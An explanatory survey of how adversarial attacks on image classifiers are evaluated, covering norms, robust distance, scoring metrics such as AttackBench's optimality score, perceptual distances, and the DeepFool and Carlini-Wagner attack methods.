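# Judging adversarial attacks on classifiers: effectiveness, maximality and fair comparison

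## What an attack on a classifier does and what its result proves

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into kinds of object or emails into spam and legitimate mail. An adversarial attack starts from an input that the classifier labels correctly and searches, within certain rules, for an altered version that it gets wrong. The survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) recounts that spam was the running example in research from 2004 to 2006. The attacker obscures "bad" words and adds "good" ones while trying to keep the message readable. Interest rose sharply about ten years later, when Szegedy and colleagues found that changes almost invisible to a human could make deep neural networks mislabel images.

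Researchers also attack their own models to measure robustness. A model looks robust if the attack has to make a large change to cause an error, or finds no error within the allowed changes. But a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. It may return an error that is farther from the original input than necessary, or miss errors in parts of the allowed region that it didn't search.

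### Inputs, changes and their sizes

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write a neural classifier as a function of a vector $x$ of $n$ numbers, such as pixel brightnesses from 0 to 1. The network computes one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the classifier's output $C(x)$ is the class with the largest number. If $x$ is correctly classified as $y$, an adversarial input is a changed version $x'$ such that $C(x') \neq y$. The definitions here are for untargeted attacks, which succeed if the classifier outputs any wrong class, rather than targeted attacks, which must produce a particular wrong class.

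The classifier's answer for $x'$ is compared with the true class of $x'$. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, explains why that matters with the example of a bank that decides on loans by algorithm. An applicant who gets the loan after a real rise in salary has changed the answer without exposing an error, while one who gets it by inventing two pets has exposed an error. In image tests, nobody relabels every $x'$ by hand. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that the usual definition instead assumes that a small enough change leaves the true class the same, so it depends on how the size of a change is measured.

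Most work measures size with one of the $L_p$ norms. For a change $v = x' - x$,

$$\|v\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^n |v_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 1$ this is the sum of the absolute changes, and with $p = 2$ it is ordinary straight-line distance. $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single coordinate. $L_0$ (not strictly a norm) counts the coordinates that changed at all. Here are two changes to an image of four pixels:

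| Change $v$ | $L_0$ | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.3, −0.4, 0) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.2, 0.2, −0.2, 0.2) | 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The concentrated change is smaller than the spread-out one under $L_0$ and $L_1$, but larger under $L_2$ and $L_\infty$. Which adversarial input is closest therefore depends on the norm. Carlini and Wagner decline to name a best norm because none perfectly matches human perception of similarity.

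The permitted set contains all the changed versions that the rules of the test allow. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, introduce it as a "set of allowed perturbations" attached to each input. For images it is usually a ball of radius $\varepsilon$, the budget, cut off where pixel values would leave the valid range:

$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{x' \in [0,1]^n : \|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon\}.$$

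Other fields need different sets of allowed changes. Modified malware must still do its damage, however many bytes differ. *Wild Patterns* describes detectors where the attacker can add instructions but not remove them.

### Two problems an attack can solve

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error:

$$\min_{x'} \|x'-x\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x') \neq y.$$

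A fixed-budget attack takes $\varepsilon$ as given and looks for the worst point inside the ball, where a loss function $L$ scores how badly the classifier does:

$$\max_{x'} L(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon.$$

Papers call both solutions "optimal". *Adversarial Example Games* (2020) uses the word for the greatest loss within a budget, and *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) uses it for the closest point that receives a different label. These can be quite different points. In an example from *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019), maximising the loss inside a large ball produced an adversarial image at distance 0.494 from the original, although the predicted label already changed at 0.178.

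The right problem to solve depends on how the result will be used. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand what networks had learned, and small changes were informative for that purpose. Someone trying to get a malicious file past a detector wants it to make a confident mistake, and a mistake by a tiny margin is of little use. For this reason, *Wild Patterns* lists the idea that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed as the main misconception in the field. Examples that cause confident mistakes also tend to fool other models, but they require larger changes, according to *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018).

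In the fixed-budget problem, maximising the loss can miss an error, because the loss is only a proxy for misclassification. The most common loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct class. Take three classes, the first one correct, and two points inside the ball. At the first point the model's probabilities are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, so the answer is right and the loss is 0.92. At the second they are 0.45, 0.54 and 0.01, so the answer is wrong but the loss is only 0.80. An attack that perfectly maximised cross-entropy would choose the first point over the second and report no error. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call a loss with this defect inconsistent, and traced many flawed evaluations to such losses. A margin loss, the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the correct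 one, avoids the problem because it is positive exactly when the classifier errs.

From the minimum-norm problem comes the robust distance of an input,

$$r(x) = \min\{\|x'-x\|_p : C(x') \neq y\},$$

where a tie between the correct class and another counts as an error, so that a smallest change exists. An input that the classifier already gets wrong has $r(x) = 0$. Robust accuracy at $\varepsilon$ is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right on their whole permitted set. When the permitted sets are balls, that is the share with $r(x) > \varepsilon$. Suppose five test images have robust distances 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.4. Then robust accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ is 60%, and the mean robust distance is 0.64.

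### What a success proves and what a failure leaves open

Anyone can quickly check a successful attack by running the classifier on $x'$ and measuring the distance to $x$. If the classifier's answer is wrong and the distance is 0.7, the robust distance is at most 0.7, regardless of how the search found $x'$. A failed attack proves much less, because either the permitted set contains no adversarial input or the search missed one, and the failure alone doesn't show which.

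An attack that keeps to the rules can therefore overestimate robustness but never underestimate it. Suppose an attack on the five images returns changes of size 0, 0.7, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.5. It has missed a smaller change that makes the classifier fail on the second image, so the measured robust accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ is 80% instead of 60%, and the mean distance is 0.76 instead of 0.64. Any valid attack gives an upper bound on robust distance and robust accuracy, but a lower bound requires a proof that no adversarial input exists within some radius.

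In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) estimated how loose the upper bounds are in practice. They call the true worst-case loss minus the loss that a particular attack achieves the model's "obscurity" to that attack. To estimate it, they attacked published defences again with a method that doesn't need gradients, the derivatives that most attacks follow to increase the loss. PixelDefend, a defence for small images, had kept 75% accuracy under the kind of attack used in its original evaluation, but fell below 10% under the new one. A denoising defence for larger images fell from 75% to 0%. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs, stayed close to its earlier 47%. The stronger attack didn't break every defence, but nobody could have told from the earlier scores which defences would hold up.

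The same thing has happened repeatedly. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on another network's softened outputs, cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then attacked it successfully on every image they tried. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) retested more than 50 models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all cases but one. For 13 models, it was more than 10% lower.

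In one of their smaller experiments, they isolated the cause by dividing all of a published model's logits by a constant. The largest logit stays the largest, so the model gives the same answer on every input and has the same adversarial inputs as before. In the original model, the gradient had vanished in nearly every coordinate and a standard attack was useless. On the rescaled model, the attack gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. Gradient masking is this loss of useful gradients without any change in the adversarial inputs. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) identifies a form of it as a common reason for apparent robustness. Faults in running the attack can also make a model look more robust than it is. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) describes six kinds, two of them previously unnoticed in popular implementations.

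Random testing is very unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure in a system that fails one time in a billion. Solving the attack problem exactly is also impractical in general. Marro and Lombardi prove that attacking classifiers built from ReLU units, the most common kind of artificial neuron, is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves the problem quickly in every case.

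Some failures of the search show up in the measured success rates. If one permitted set lies inside another, the true success rate can't be higher on the smaller set. So when *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) tightens a cap on the allowed changes, it treats any rise in measured success as an artefact of the optimiser. Passing this check is only weak evidence that the search works well, because an attack can be consistently bad.

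### Effectiveness and maximality

The two shortcomings of a search correspond to two demands. Effectiveness is how near an attack's result comes to the closest adversarial input. Maximality is how fully the attack exhausts the adversarial region, the part of the permitted set on which the classifier is wrong:

$$A_\varepsilon(x) = \{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x) : C(x') \neq y\}.$$

An attack is maximal in the weak sense if it returns a member of $A_\varepsilon(x)$ whenever one exists, and in the strong sense if it returns the whole region.

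These two words are plain descriptions, not an established pair of technical terms. For the first idea, Ji, Zhang and Wang (2018), in *EagleEye*, use "minimality principle" for the attacker's habit of seeking the least distortion that works, and *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) calls the search for the closest point the "optimal evasion problem". Thoroughness is usually called "completeness" or "coverage".

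Perfect effectiveness implies the weak form at every budget, so one run per input is enough for all budgets. Suppose an attack always returns the closest adversarial input $x^*$. If $A_\varepsilon(x)$ contains a point $z$ for a given $\varepsilon$, then $x^*$ is at least as close to $x$ as $z$ is, so it also lies within $\varepsilon$ and the attack has found a member. If $A_\varepsilon(x)$ is empty, $x^*$ lies outside the ball and the attack correctly reports no adversarial input within $\varepsilon$.

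The argument holds only if the permitted sets are balls in the norm that the attack minimises. If both changes in the table cause errors and no others do, a perfect $L_2$ attack returns the spread-out one. Its $L_1$ size is 0.8, which exceeds an $L_1$ budget of 0.75, so the attack misses the concentrated change, which that budget allows. The argument still holds approximately when the attack is good but not perfect. If the changes it finds are never more than 10% larger than the smallest change that causes an error, then at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ it can miss only inputs whose robust distance lies between about 0.455 and 0.5.

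For balls in a single norm, effectiveness is almost equivalent to having the weak form at every budget. An attack with the weak form at every budget can find the robust distance by bisection, trying $\varepsilon = 0.5$, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the outcome, and so on. If the distance lies between 0 and 1, ten runs determine it to within 0.001. Having the weak form at only one budget is not enough, because the attack may return a point far from the closest one, as the pair 0.494 and 0.178 showed.

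The strong form is different. Suppose a classifier of single numbers is correct at $x = 0.5$ and wrong on two intervals, from 0.10 to 0.35 and from 0.60 to 0.62. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, both intervals lie in the permitted set. A perfectly effective attack returns 0.60, at distance 0.1, and stops. It does not reveal the other interval, which contains about 93% of the adversarial region. A developer who repaired the model around 0.60 would raise the robust distance from 0.1 to 0.15 but leave most of the failures in place.

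Mądry and colleagues tested real networks by restarting an attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. They found many separate peaks of the loss, about as far apart as random points in the ball and in nearly perpendicular directions. The peaks had very similar heights, which is encouraging for an attack that needs only one error. But because the peaks are so spread out, finding one error is little help in locating the others.

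### Fair to the model, fair to the rivals

A fair attack is tailored to the model it targets. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had already been tested against attacks designed for them, and circumvented every one. One defence kept only the $k$ largest activations in each layer of the network, so tiny changes to the input made the output jump and the gradient was useless to an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated a smoothed gradient from 20,000 small perturbations, which cut accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16%. They conclude that such tailoring can't be automated. Carlini and colleagues also warn that no attack is strongest on all models and that attacks run with default settings prove little. A fair attack must also stay within the limits of the defence's claim. If a defence is claimed to withstand $L_2$ changes up to 1.5, an adversarial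 input that requires a larger change may be worth knowing about, but it doesn't refute the claim.

Comparing rival attacks fairly means giving them the same model, inputs, norm, budget and amount of computation. Counting iterations is a poor way to equalise computation, partly because attacks can use different numbers of queries (forward or backward passes through the model) per iteration. The two kinds of fairness can also conflict. An evaluator who spends a week fitting one attack to a defence and runs its competitor on default settings learns little about which attack is better, but may still have the best available estimate of the model's robustness.

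## Scoring an attack by the size of the changes it needs

For each input $i$ in a test set of $N$ inputs, let $d_i$ be the size of the smallest change the attack found that makes the classifier wrong. This distance is $0$ if the classifier was already wrong on the unchanged input, and $\infty$ if the attack found no change that works. The usual scores summarize these $N$ distances as one number or one curve.

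A minimum-norm attack returns such a distance directly. A fixed-budget attack only succeeds or fails at the $\varepsilon$ it receives, so the evaluator has to run it several times. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for comparing attacks, doubles $\varepsilon$ after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one budget that works and one that doesn't, then bisects between the two. It allows ten runs in all. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) ran such attacks at a small set of preset budgets and kept the smallest change that worked. Preset budgets that are far apart make a fixed-budget attack look worse than it is.

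Two imaginary attacks show how much depends on the choice of score. The classifier gets all four inputs right before any change.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1 | 2 | 4 | fails |
| Attack B | 2 | 2.2 | 3 | 4 |

### Success rate at one budget

The success rate at $\varepsilon$ is the share of inputs with $d_i \le \varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 2$, A succeeds on 50% of the inputs and B on 25%. At $\varepsilon = 3$, A still succeeds on 50%, but B succeeds on 75%. An author who reports only one budget can therefore choose it to make either attack look better. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) gives this sensitivity to $\varepsilon$ as the score's main weakness.

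The ranking of two models can also reverse when the limit changes. Kotyan and Vargas (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Assessment*, attacked two kinds of image network, ResNet and CapsNet, on 100 random images under an $L_\infty$ limit. With a limit of 3, the attack fooled ResNet on 71% of the images and CapsNet on 34%. With a limit of 10, it fooled ResNet on 83% and CapsNet on 97%. They also compared two search algorithms for an attack that changes only a few pixels of an image. Against ResNet, the first algorithm succeeded on more images with 1, 3 and 5 pixels, but the second did better with 10, by 85% to 79%. That six-image gap could be chance, but the reversal between the two networks is too large to be.

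The success rate also doesn't distinguish near misses from complete failures. At $\varepsilon = 2$, B's change of size 2.2 on the second input counts the same as A finding nothing on the fourth.

A smaller problem is that papers compute success rates over different sets of inputs. Cinà and colleagues include the inputs the classifier already gets wrong, counting them as successes with a change of size 0, while Zhang and colleagues leave them out. If a model has 80% clean accuracy (accuracy on unchanged inputs) and an attack fools it on half of the inputs it gets right, the success rate is 60% by the first convention and 50% by the second.

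### Mean and median distance

Evaluators of minimum-norm attacks often average the distance over successes only, because a single failure would make the overall mean infinite. Zhang and colleagues do this on the grounds that "distortion makes no sense for a failure".

Attacks tend to fail on the hardest inputs, and leaving those inputs out lowers the mean distance. A's mean is 2.33 over three successes, and B's is 2.8 over four. If A had searched better and found the adversarial input at distance 4 that B found on the fourth input, its mean would have risen to 2.75. Any new success at a distance above the current mean makes the score worse, so A scores better by failing on such inputs.

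Zhang and colleagues got a similar result with handwritten digits. Against an ordinary network, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an early single-step attack, succeeded on 89% of the images, with a mean $L_2$ size of 5.02. After adversarial training it succeeded on only 15%, and the mean fell to 4.53. The means alone would suggest that the defence had made the network slightly easier to fool. Zhang and colleagues prevent this mistake by printing the success rate next to the mean, but a mean quoted alone is nearly useless unless the attack succeeded on every image.

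The median can handle failures because it depends only on the order of the distances. Cinà and colleagues describe it as the budget at which half of the attacks succeed, which gives 2 for A and 2.2 for B. Software that averages the two middle values would give 3 and 2.6, reversing the result, though this rarely matters on a test set of thousands of images. The median doesn't reflect how an attack performs on the harder half of the inputs. A's median would still be 2 if A failed on both the third and the fourth input.

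### The robustness curve and the area under it

The robustness curve keeps all the distances. It plots the robust accuracy that the attack measures,

$$\rho_a(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\,\big|\{i : d_i > \varepsilon\}\big|,$$

against $\varepsilon$. It starts at the clean accuracy and steps down by $1/N$ each time $\varepsilon$ reaches another of the distances. A stronger attack produces a lower curve. For A the measured robust accuracy at budgets 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 75%, 50%, 50% and 25%, and for B it is 100%, 75%, 25% and 0%. The curves cross between 2 and 3, so neither attack is better at every budget.

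To rank attacks whose curves cross, one can compare the areas under the curves up to some limit $\varepsilon_0$. The area has a simple meaning in terms of the distances. The curve is an average of $N$ simpler curves, one per input, each of which equals 1 while $\varepsilon < d_i$ and 0 afterwards. The area under one of these up to $\varepsilon_0$ is the length of the stretch on which it equals 1. This length is $d_i$ if the attack succeeds before $\varepsilon_0$, and $\varepsilon_0$ otherwise. Therefore

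$$\int_0^{\varepsilon_0} \rho_a(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \min(d_i, \varepsilon_0).$$

The area is therefore a mean distance in which original mistakes count as 0 and failures count as $\varepsilon_0$, so an attack no longer gains by failing on hard inputs. Up to $\varepsilon_0 = 4$, A's area is $(1+2+4+4)/4 = 2.75$ and B's is $(2+2.2+3+4)/4 = 2.8$.

The limit determines how much each failure adds to an attack's area. With $\varepsilon_0 = 5$, A's area rises to 3 while B's stays at 2.8, so B wins. An evaluator who sets the limit after seeing the results can therefore sometimes decide which attack wins.

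Areas for different models aren't comparable either, because each curve starts at the model's clean accuracy. If the test set contained four more inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack, A's area up to 4 would fall from 2.75 to 1.375, although A would be no more effective.

### The optimality score

Cinà and colleagues deal with both problems by comparing each attack with a hypothetical reference attack, whose distance on each input is the smallest that any tested attack achieved. For A and B together, the reference distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The limit $\varepsilon_0$ is the smallest budget at which the reference attack leaves no input correctly classified, which is the largest reference distance, here 4.

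Write $\rho$ for the clean accuracy. An attack that never succeeds below $\varepsilon_0$ has a flat curve at height $\rho$, and the area under it is a box of size $\rho\,\varepsilon_0$. The optimality score is the part of the box that the attack removes, divided by the part that the reference attack removes:

$$\xi_a = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - \text{area}_a}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - \text{area}_{\text{ref}}}.$$

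The published formula has $\rho(\varepsilon_0)$ in place of $\rho$, although the surrounding text makes clear that $\rho$ is the clean accuracy. The reference attack's robust accuracy at $\varepsilon_0$ is zero by definition, so a reader who implemented the formula as printed would get the attack's area divided by the reference area. That ratio is never below 1 and grows as the attack gets worse. In Cinà and colleagues' example, $\rho$ is 95% and $\varepsilon_0$ is 2.5, so the box has area 2.375.

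Substituting the formula for the area turns the score's numerator and denominator into sums over the inputs, with a common factor $1/N$ that cancels. An input that the classifier originally gets right contributes $\varepsilon_0 - d_i$ to an attack's sum if the attack succeeds below $\varepsilon_0$, and nothing otherwise. In the example, the sums are $3 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 5$ for A, $2 + 1.8 + 1 + 0 = 4.8$ for B and $3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6$ for the reference attack, so A scores $5/6 \approx 0.83$ and B scores $4.8/6 = 0.80$. Adding four inputs that the classifier already gets wrong would not change these scores, because such inputs contribute nothing to either sum.

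The reference depends on which attacks are compared. Suppose we add a third attack, C, which needs changes of size 1, 1, 3 and 4. The reference distance on the second input falls from 2 to 1, and the reference attack's total rises from 6 to 7. A's score falls to $5/7 \approx 0.71$ and B's to $4.8/7 \approx 0.69$, though neither attack has changed.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate at $\varepsilon = 2$ | 50% | 25% | 50% |
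| Success rate at $\varepsilon = 3$ | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Success rate with no limit | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mean over successes only | 2.33 | 2.80 | 2.25 |
| Budget at which half succeed | 2 | 2.2 | 1 |
| Area up to $\varepsilon_0 = 4$ | 2.75 | 2.80 | 2.25 |
| Optimality score, A and B tested | 0.83 | 0.80 | – |
| Optimality score, all three tested | 0.71 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

Cinà and colleagues store the results of every attack, so when a new one improves the reference, they can recalculate all the scores without rerunning any attacks. But a score copied into a paper goes out of date, and it means little without the list of attacks used to calculate it.

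On a single model, a new attack that leaves $\varepsilon_0$ unchanged can't reorder the older attacks, because it changes only the denominator they share. But AttackBench averages scores over several models to produce its final ranking, and there the order can change. Suppose that on a second model, where C doesn't improve on the existing attacks, A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.73. Without C, A leads on average by 0.767 to 0.765. With C, B leads by 0.708 to 0.707. Small differences in the averaged score are therefore weak evidence that one attack is better than another.

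One very hard input can push all the scores towards 1. Suppose B needed a change of 40 on the fourth input instead of 4, with A still failing there. Then $\varepsilon_0$ would be 40 and the scores of A and B would be 0.991 and 0.989, yet the attacks would be no closer to the reference on the other three inputs. The score also gives no credit for fooling the classifier on the hardest input, because a success at exactly $\varepsilon_0$ contributes zero. B therefore ranks below A, even though B succeeds on all four inputs and A fails on one. AttackBench also reports the success rate with no limit on the change, which exposes A's failure. Without a limit, an attack ought to succeed every time, so a rate below 100% suggests a fault in the attack or its code.

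A score of 1 means that no tested attack found a closer adversarial example for any input, but much closer ones may still exist. The reference in AttackBench pools more than a hundred implementations, which makes it hard to beat, but they all follow gradients and could all miss the same errors. One of the benchmark's models uses the $k$-largest-activations defence, which Tramèr and colleagues broke with a tailored attack, but the benchmark includes no attack tailored to that defence. On that model in particular, a high score may mean only that an attack is as good as the other general-purpose ones.

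### Is the smallest change worth finding?

Under all of these scores, a smaller change is a better result. It isn't obvious that an attacker should care, partly because the smallest change produces the least confident mistake possible. If the wrong class's logit were higher by some positive margin at the closest adversarial input, a slightly smaller change would still cause the error, because a neural network's logits vary continuously, and that input wouldn't be the closest. The closest adversarial input must therefore lie exactly on the boundary between two classes, where rounding or a little noise may undo the error.

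Small changes transferred less well to other models in an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who made adversarial images for one network and then tested them on the same network with a smoothing filter in front of it. The attack with the smallest changes, of mean $L_2$ size 2.91, worked on 68% of the images. The Carlini and Wagner attack, at 4.75, worked on 82%, and an iterative gradient attack, at 5.14, worked on all of them. Size wasn't the only factor, though. On an adversarially trained version of the network, none of the six attacks worked on more than 12% of the images, although most of the changes were about twice as large.

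The best-supported objection to scoring attacks by norm is that norms are poor measures of what people notice, and small changes are usually wanted so that people won't notice them. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, found that 27 of 32 widely cited papers used pixel norms in their attacks. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match perception.

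They tested the assumption on the 42 of 68 online recruits who passed attention checks. Each participant looked at a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a change until it became just noticeable. If people judged changes by some $L_p$ norm, all the just-noticeable versions of a photograph would have the same size in that norm, but they did not. For the panda, the median $L_1$ size was 1,068,581 when the change followed the FGSM attack and 8,928 when it consisted of scattered coloured dots.

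This comparison rules out only $L_1$. To rule out every $p$ at once, Sen and colleagues used changes that alter exactly $s$ colour values by the same amount $a$. The $L_p$ size of such a change is $a\,s^{1/p}$, so people who judge by any $L_p$ norm should notice two changes with the same $s$ at the same $a$. With $s = 288$ on the cat, the median $a$ at which people noticed the change was 37 when the altered values lay around the eyes and 62 when they were scattered across the picture, which no choice of $p$ can explain. Structural similarity (SSIM), earth mover's distance and the distance between a network's internal representations also failed. The $L_3$ norm came closest, though it still varied a good deal.

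People seem to agree about which images look alike. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), twenty participants ranked altered images and differed from one another by less than one choice on average, but their ranking differed from the $L_1$ ranking by more than one choice. This leaves room for a distance that matches people's shared judgment better than $L_1$ does.

A norm can overestimate or underestimate how visible a change is. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation is hard to see but large in any $L_p$ norm. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), 598 online workers saw pairs of images for three seconds and picked the one they thought was real. They chose the adversarial image 47.6% of the time when the attack had changed its colours and 43.3% when it had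 changed its textures, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Kotyan and Vargas show an image that became unrecognisable after a change of $L_2$ size 356. They compare this with 765 as the most that changing a single pixel can produce, but 765 is the $L_1$ maximum. The $L_2$ maximum is about 442, which is still larger than 356, so changing one pixel can produce a larger $L_2$ size than a change that makes an image unrecognisable.

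A small norm doesn't guarantee that the true class stays the same. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows a handwritten 7 and a handwritten 9 that are only 3.21 apart in $L_2$. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the average FGSM change on digits was larger than that. This problem directly affects the area and the optimality score, because both count every budget up to $\varepsilon_0$ equally, including budgets large enough to permit some images that really belong to another class.

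LPIPS, which compares two images by the activations they produce in a trained network, is a more promising distance. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), LPIPS distances computed with the AlexNet network correlated at 0.94 with how easily people spotted adversarial images from seven kinds of attack. This seems to conflict with the failure of network representations in the experiment by Sen and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Sen and colleagues used only the last hidden layer of a different network, and they tested whether the distance was constant at the point where people first notice a change. That test is stricter, so a distance can fail it and still rank attacks well by visibility.

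A defender of smallest distances can answer much of this by saying that the distance measures the model, whatever the attacker's goal. If the robust distance of an image is 1.5, then no change smaller than 1.5 causes any error, whether or not the error is confident or transferable. The robust distance is thus a lower limit on the change any attacker working in that norm needs, and estimating it requires the attack that finds the smallest changes. Fixed-budget attacks are the right way to measure how much damage an attacker who wants confident errors can do.

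I think this settles the points about confidence and transfer, but it doesn't settle the one about visibility.

An attacker who rotates an image slightly is not bound by a small $L_2$ radius, so the evaluator may need another distance. The idea of a closest adversarial input works with any distance. In *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019) ran an attack in the style of Carlini and Wagner that minimised LPIPS instead of a norm. With only added pixel noise, the attack fooled the classifier on every image at an average LPIPS distance of 0.231. When it could also shift pixels slightly sideways, the average fell to 0.158. No people judged those images, so whether the changes became less visible depends on how well LPIPS matches human perception.

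## How attacks search for the closest adversarial input

For a linear classifier, a formula gives the closest adversarial input exactly. Deep networks have no known formula of this kind, so several minimum-norm attacks approximate the network as linear at each step and apply the linear formula to that approximation.

### The linear case

Take a classifier with two classes that computes a score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and picks the class by the sign of the score. Suppose it gets $x$ right, with $f(x) > 0$. A change $v$ alters the score by $w \cdot v$, so it reaches the boundary between the classes when $w \cdot v = -f(x)$. Hölder's inequality limits how much a change of a given size can alter the score:

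$$|w \cdot v| \le \|w\|_q\,\|v\|_p, \qquad \tfrac{1}{p} + \tfrac{1}{q} = 1.$$

For every $w$ there is a change that makes the two sides equal, so the robust distance in the $L_p$ norm is

$$r(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_q}.$$

The norm in the denominator is the dual of the norm that measures the change. $L_2$ is its own dual, while $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ are duals of each other.

With $w = (3, 4)$, $b = -10$ and $x = (4, 2)$, the score is 10. The weights have size 5 in $L_2$, 7 in $L_1$ and 4 in $L_\infty$. The robust distance is therefore $10/5 = 2$ in $L_2$, $10/7 \approx 1.43$ in $L_\infty$ and $10/4 = 2.5$ in $L_1$. A different change attains each of these distances:

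| Closest in | Change | $L_1$ size | $L_2$ size | $L_\infty$ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | (0, −2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| $L_2$ | (−1.2, −1.6) | 2.8 | 2 | 1.6 |
| $L_\infty$ | (−1.43, −1.43) | 2.86 | 2.02 | 1.43 |

The $L_1$ change puts everything into the coordinate with the larger weight, the $L_\infty$ change moves both coordinates by the same amount, and the $L_2$ change is parallel to $w$. Each change is the smallest possible in its own norm but not in the other two. In this example, the $L_2$ size of the $L_\infty$ change is only 1% larger than the minimum, while that of the $L_1$ change is 25% larger.

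With more than two classes, the same formula applies to the difference between the correct class's score and each wrong class's score. The smallest of the resulting distances is the robust distance.

Limits on the coordinates make the problem slightly harder. If no coordinate may fall below 0, the $L_1$ change in the table is not allowed, because it leads to (4, −0.5). Clipping that point to (4, 0) doesn't give an adversarial input, because the score there is still 2. The smallest allowed change lowers the second coordinate by 2 and the first by 2/3, for a total of 2.67.

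### Repeated linearisation

The DeepFool attack (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats the network as linear around the current point. It computes every class's logit and gradient there, finds the nearest boundary of this linear model, and moves to it. Because the real network isn't linear, one step may not change the label, so DeepFool repeats the process from each new point until the network misclassifies the input. It lengthens the total change by 2% to make sure the input crosses the boundary. For two classes, this procedure is Newton's method for finding a zero of a function.

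Each step takes one forward pass and a gradient for each class, and the attack is fast because it usually needs few steps. On a small network for handwritten digits, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report 110 milliseconds per image, compared with over 4 seconds for Szegedy and colleagues' method. The average change was also smaller, at 0.20 of the image's own $L_2$ norm compared with 0.25. FGSM needed 1.0, but it was at a disadvantage because it used a single $\varepsilon$ for the whole test set, large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images.

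Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say themselves that the method is greedy and may not reach the smallest change. After the first step, it looks for the shortest way to the boundary from wherever it is, and no longer from the original input. Even a single step can go badly wrong. Consider a classifier of two numbers $u$ and $v$ that is right wherever the margin

$$g(u, v) = 2 - u - 3\max(0,\, v - 0.5)$$

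is positive, and let the original input be $(0, 0)$. The term with the maximum is a ReLU unit, and it is off at the original input, so the gradient there shows only the effect of $u$. DeepFool moves to $(2, 0)$, finds itself on the boundary and stops at distance 2. But raising $v$ past 0.5 switches the unit on, and after that $v$ lowers the margin three times as fast as $u$ does. The closest adversarial input is $(0.35, 1.05)$, at a distance of about 1.11. DeepFool's change is 81% too large, although its only step was exactly right for the linear model it used.

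### A penalty with an adjustable weight

Carlini and Wagner put the distance into the quantity that the attack minimises. Their $L_2$ attack looks for the lowest value of

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max(m(x'),\, 0),$$

where the margin $m(x')$ is positive until the error occurs. In the original attack the error has to be a particular wrong class, and $m$ is the amount by which the highest other logit exceeds that class's logit. To find the closest error of any kind, they attack every wrong class in turn and keep the best result.

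The weight $c$ sets the balance between staying close to $x$ and causing an error. If it is too small, the search stays near $x$ and never causes an error. If it is too large, the first steps take the steepest route towards an error, regardless of distance. On handwritten digits, the attack rarely worked with $c$ below 0.1, and above 1 it always worked but with larger changes. The smallest $c$ that works is usually a good choice. It gave a change within 5% of the one from the best $c$ on 70% of the inputs, and within 30% on 98%. The right value varies from input to input, so the attack finds it by binary search, rerunning the whole minimisation for each value.

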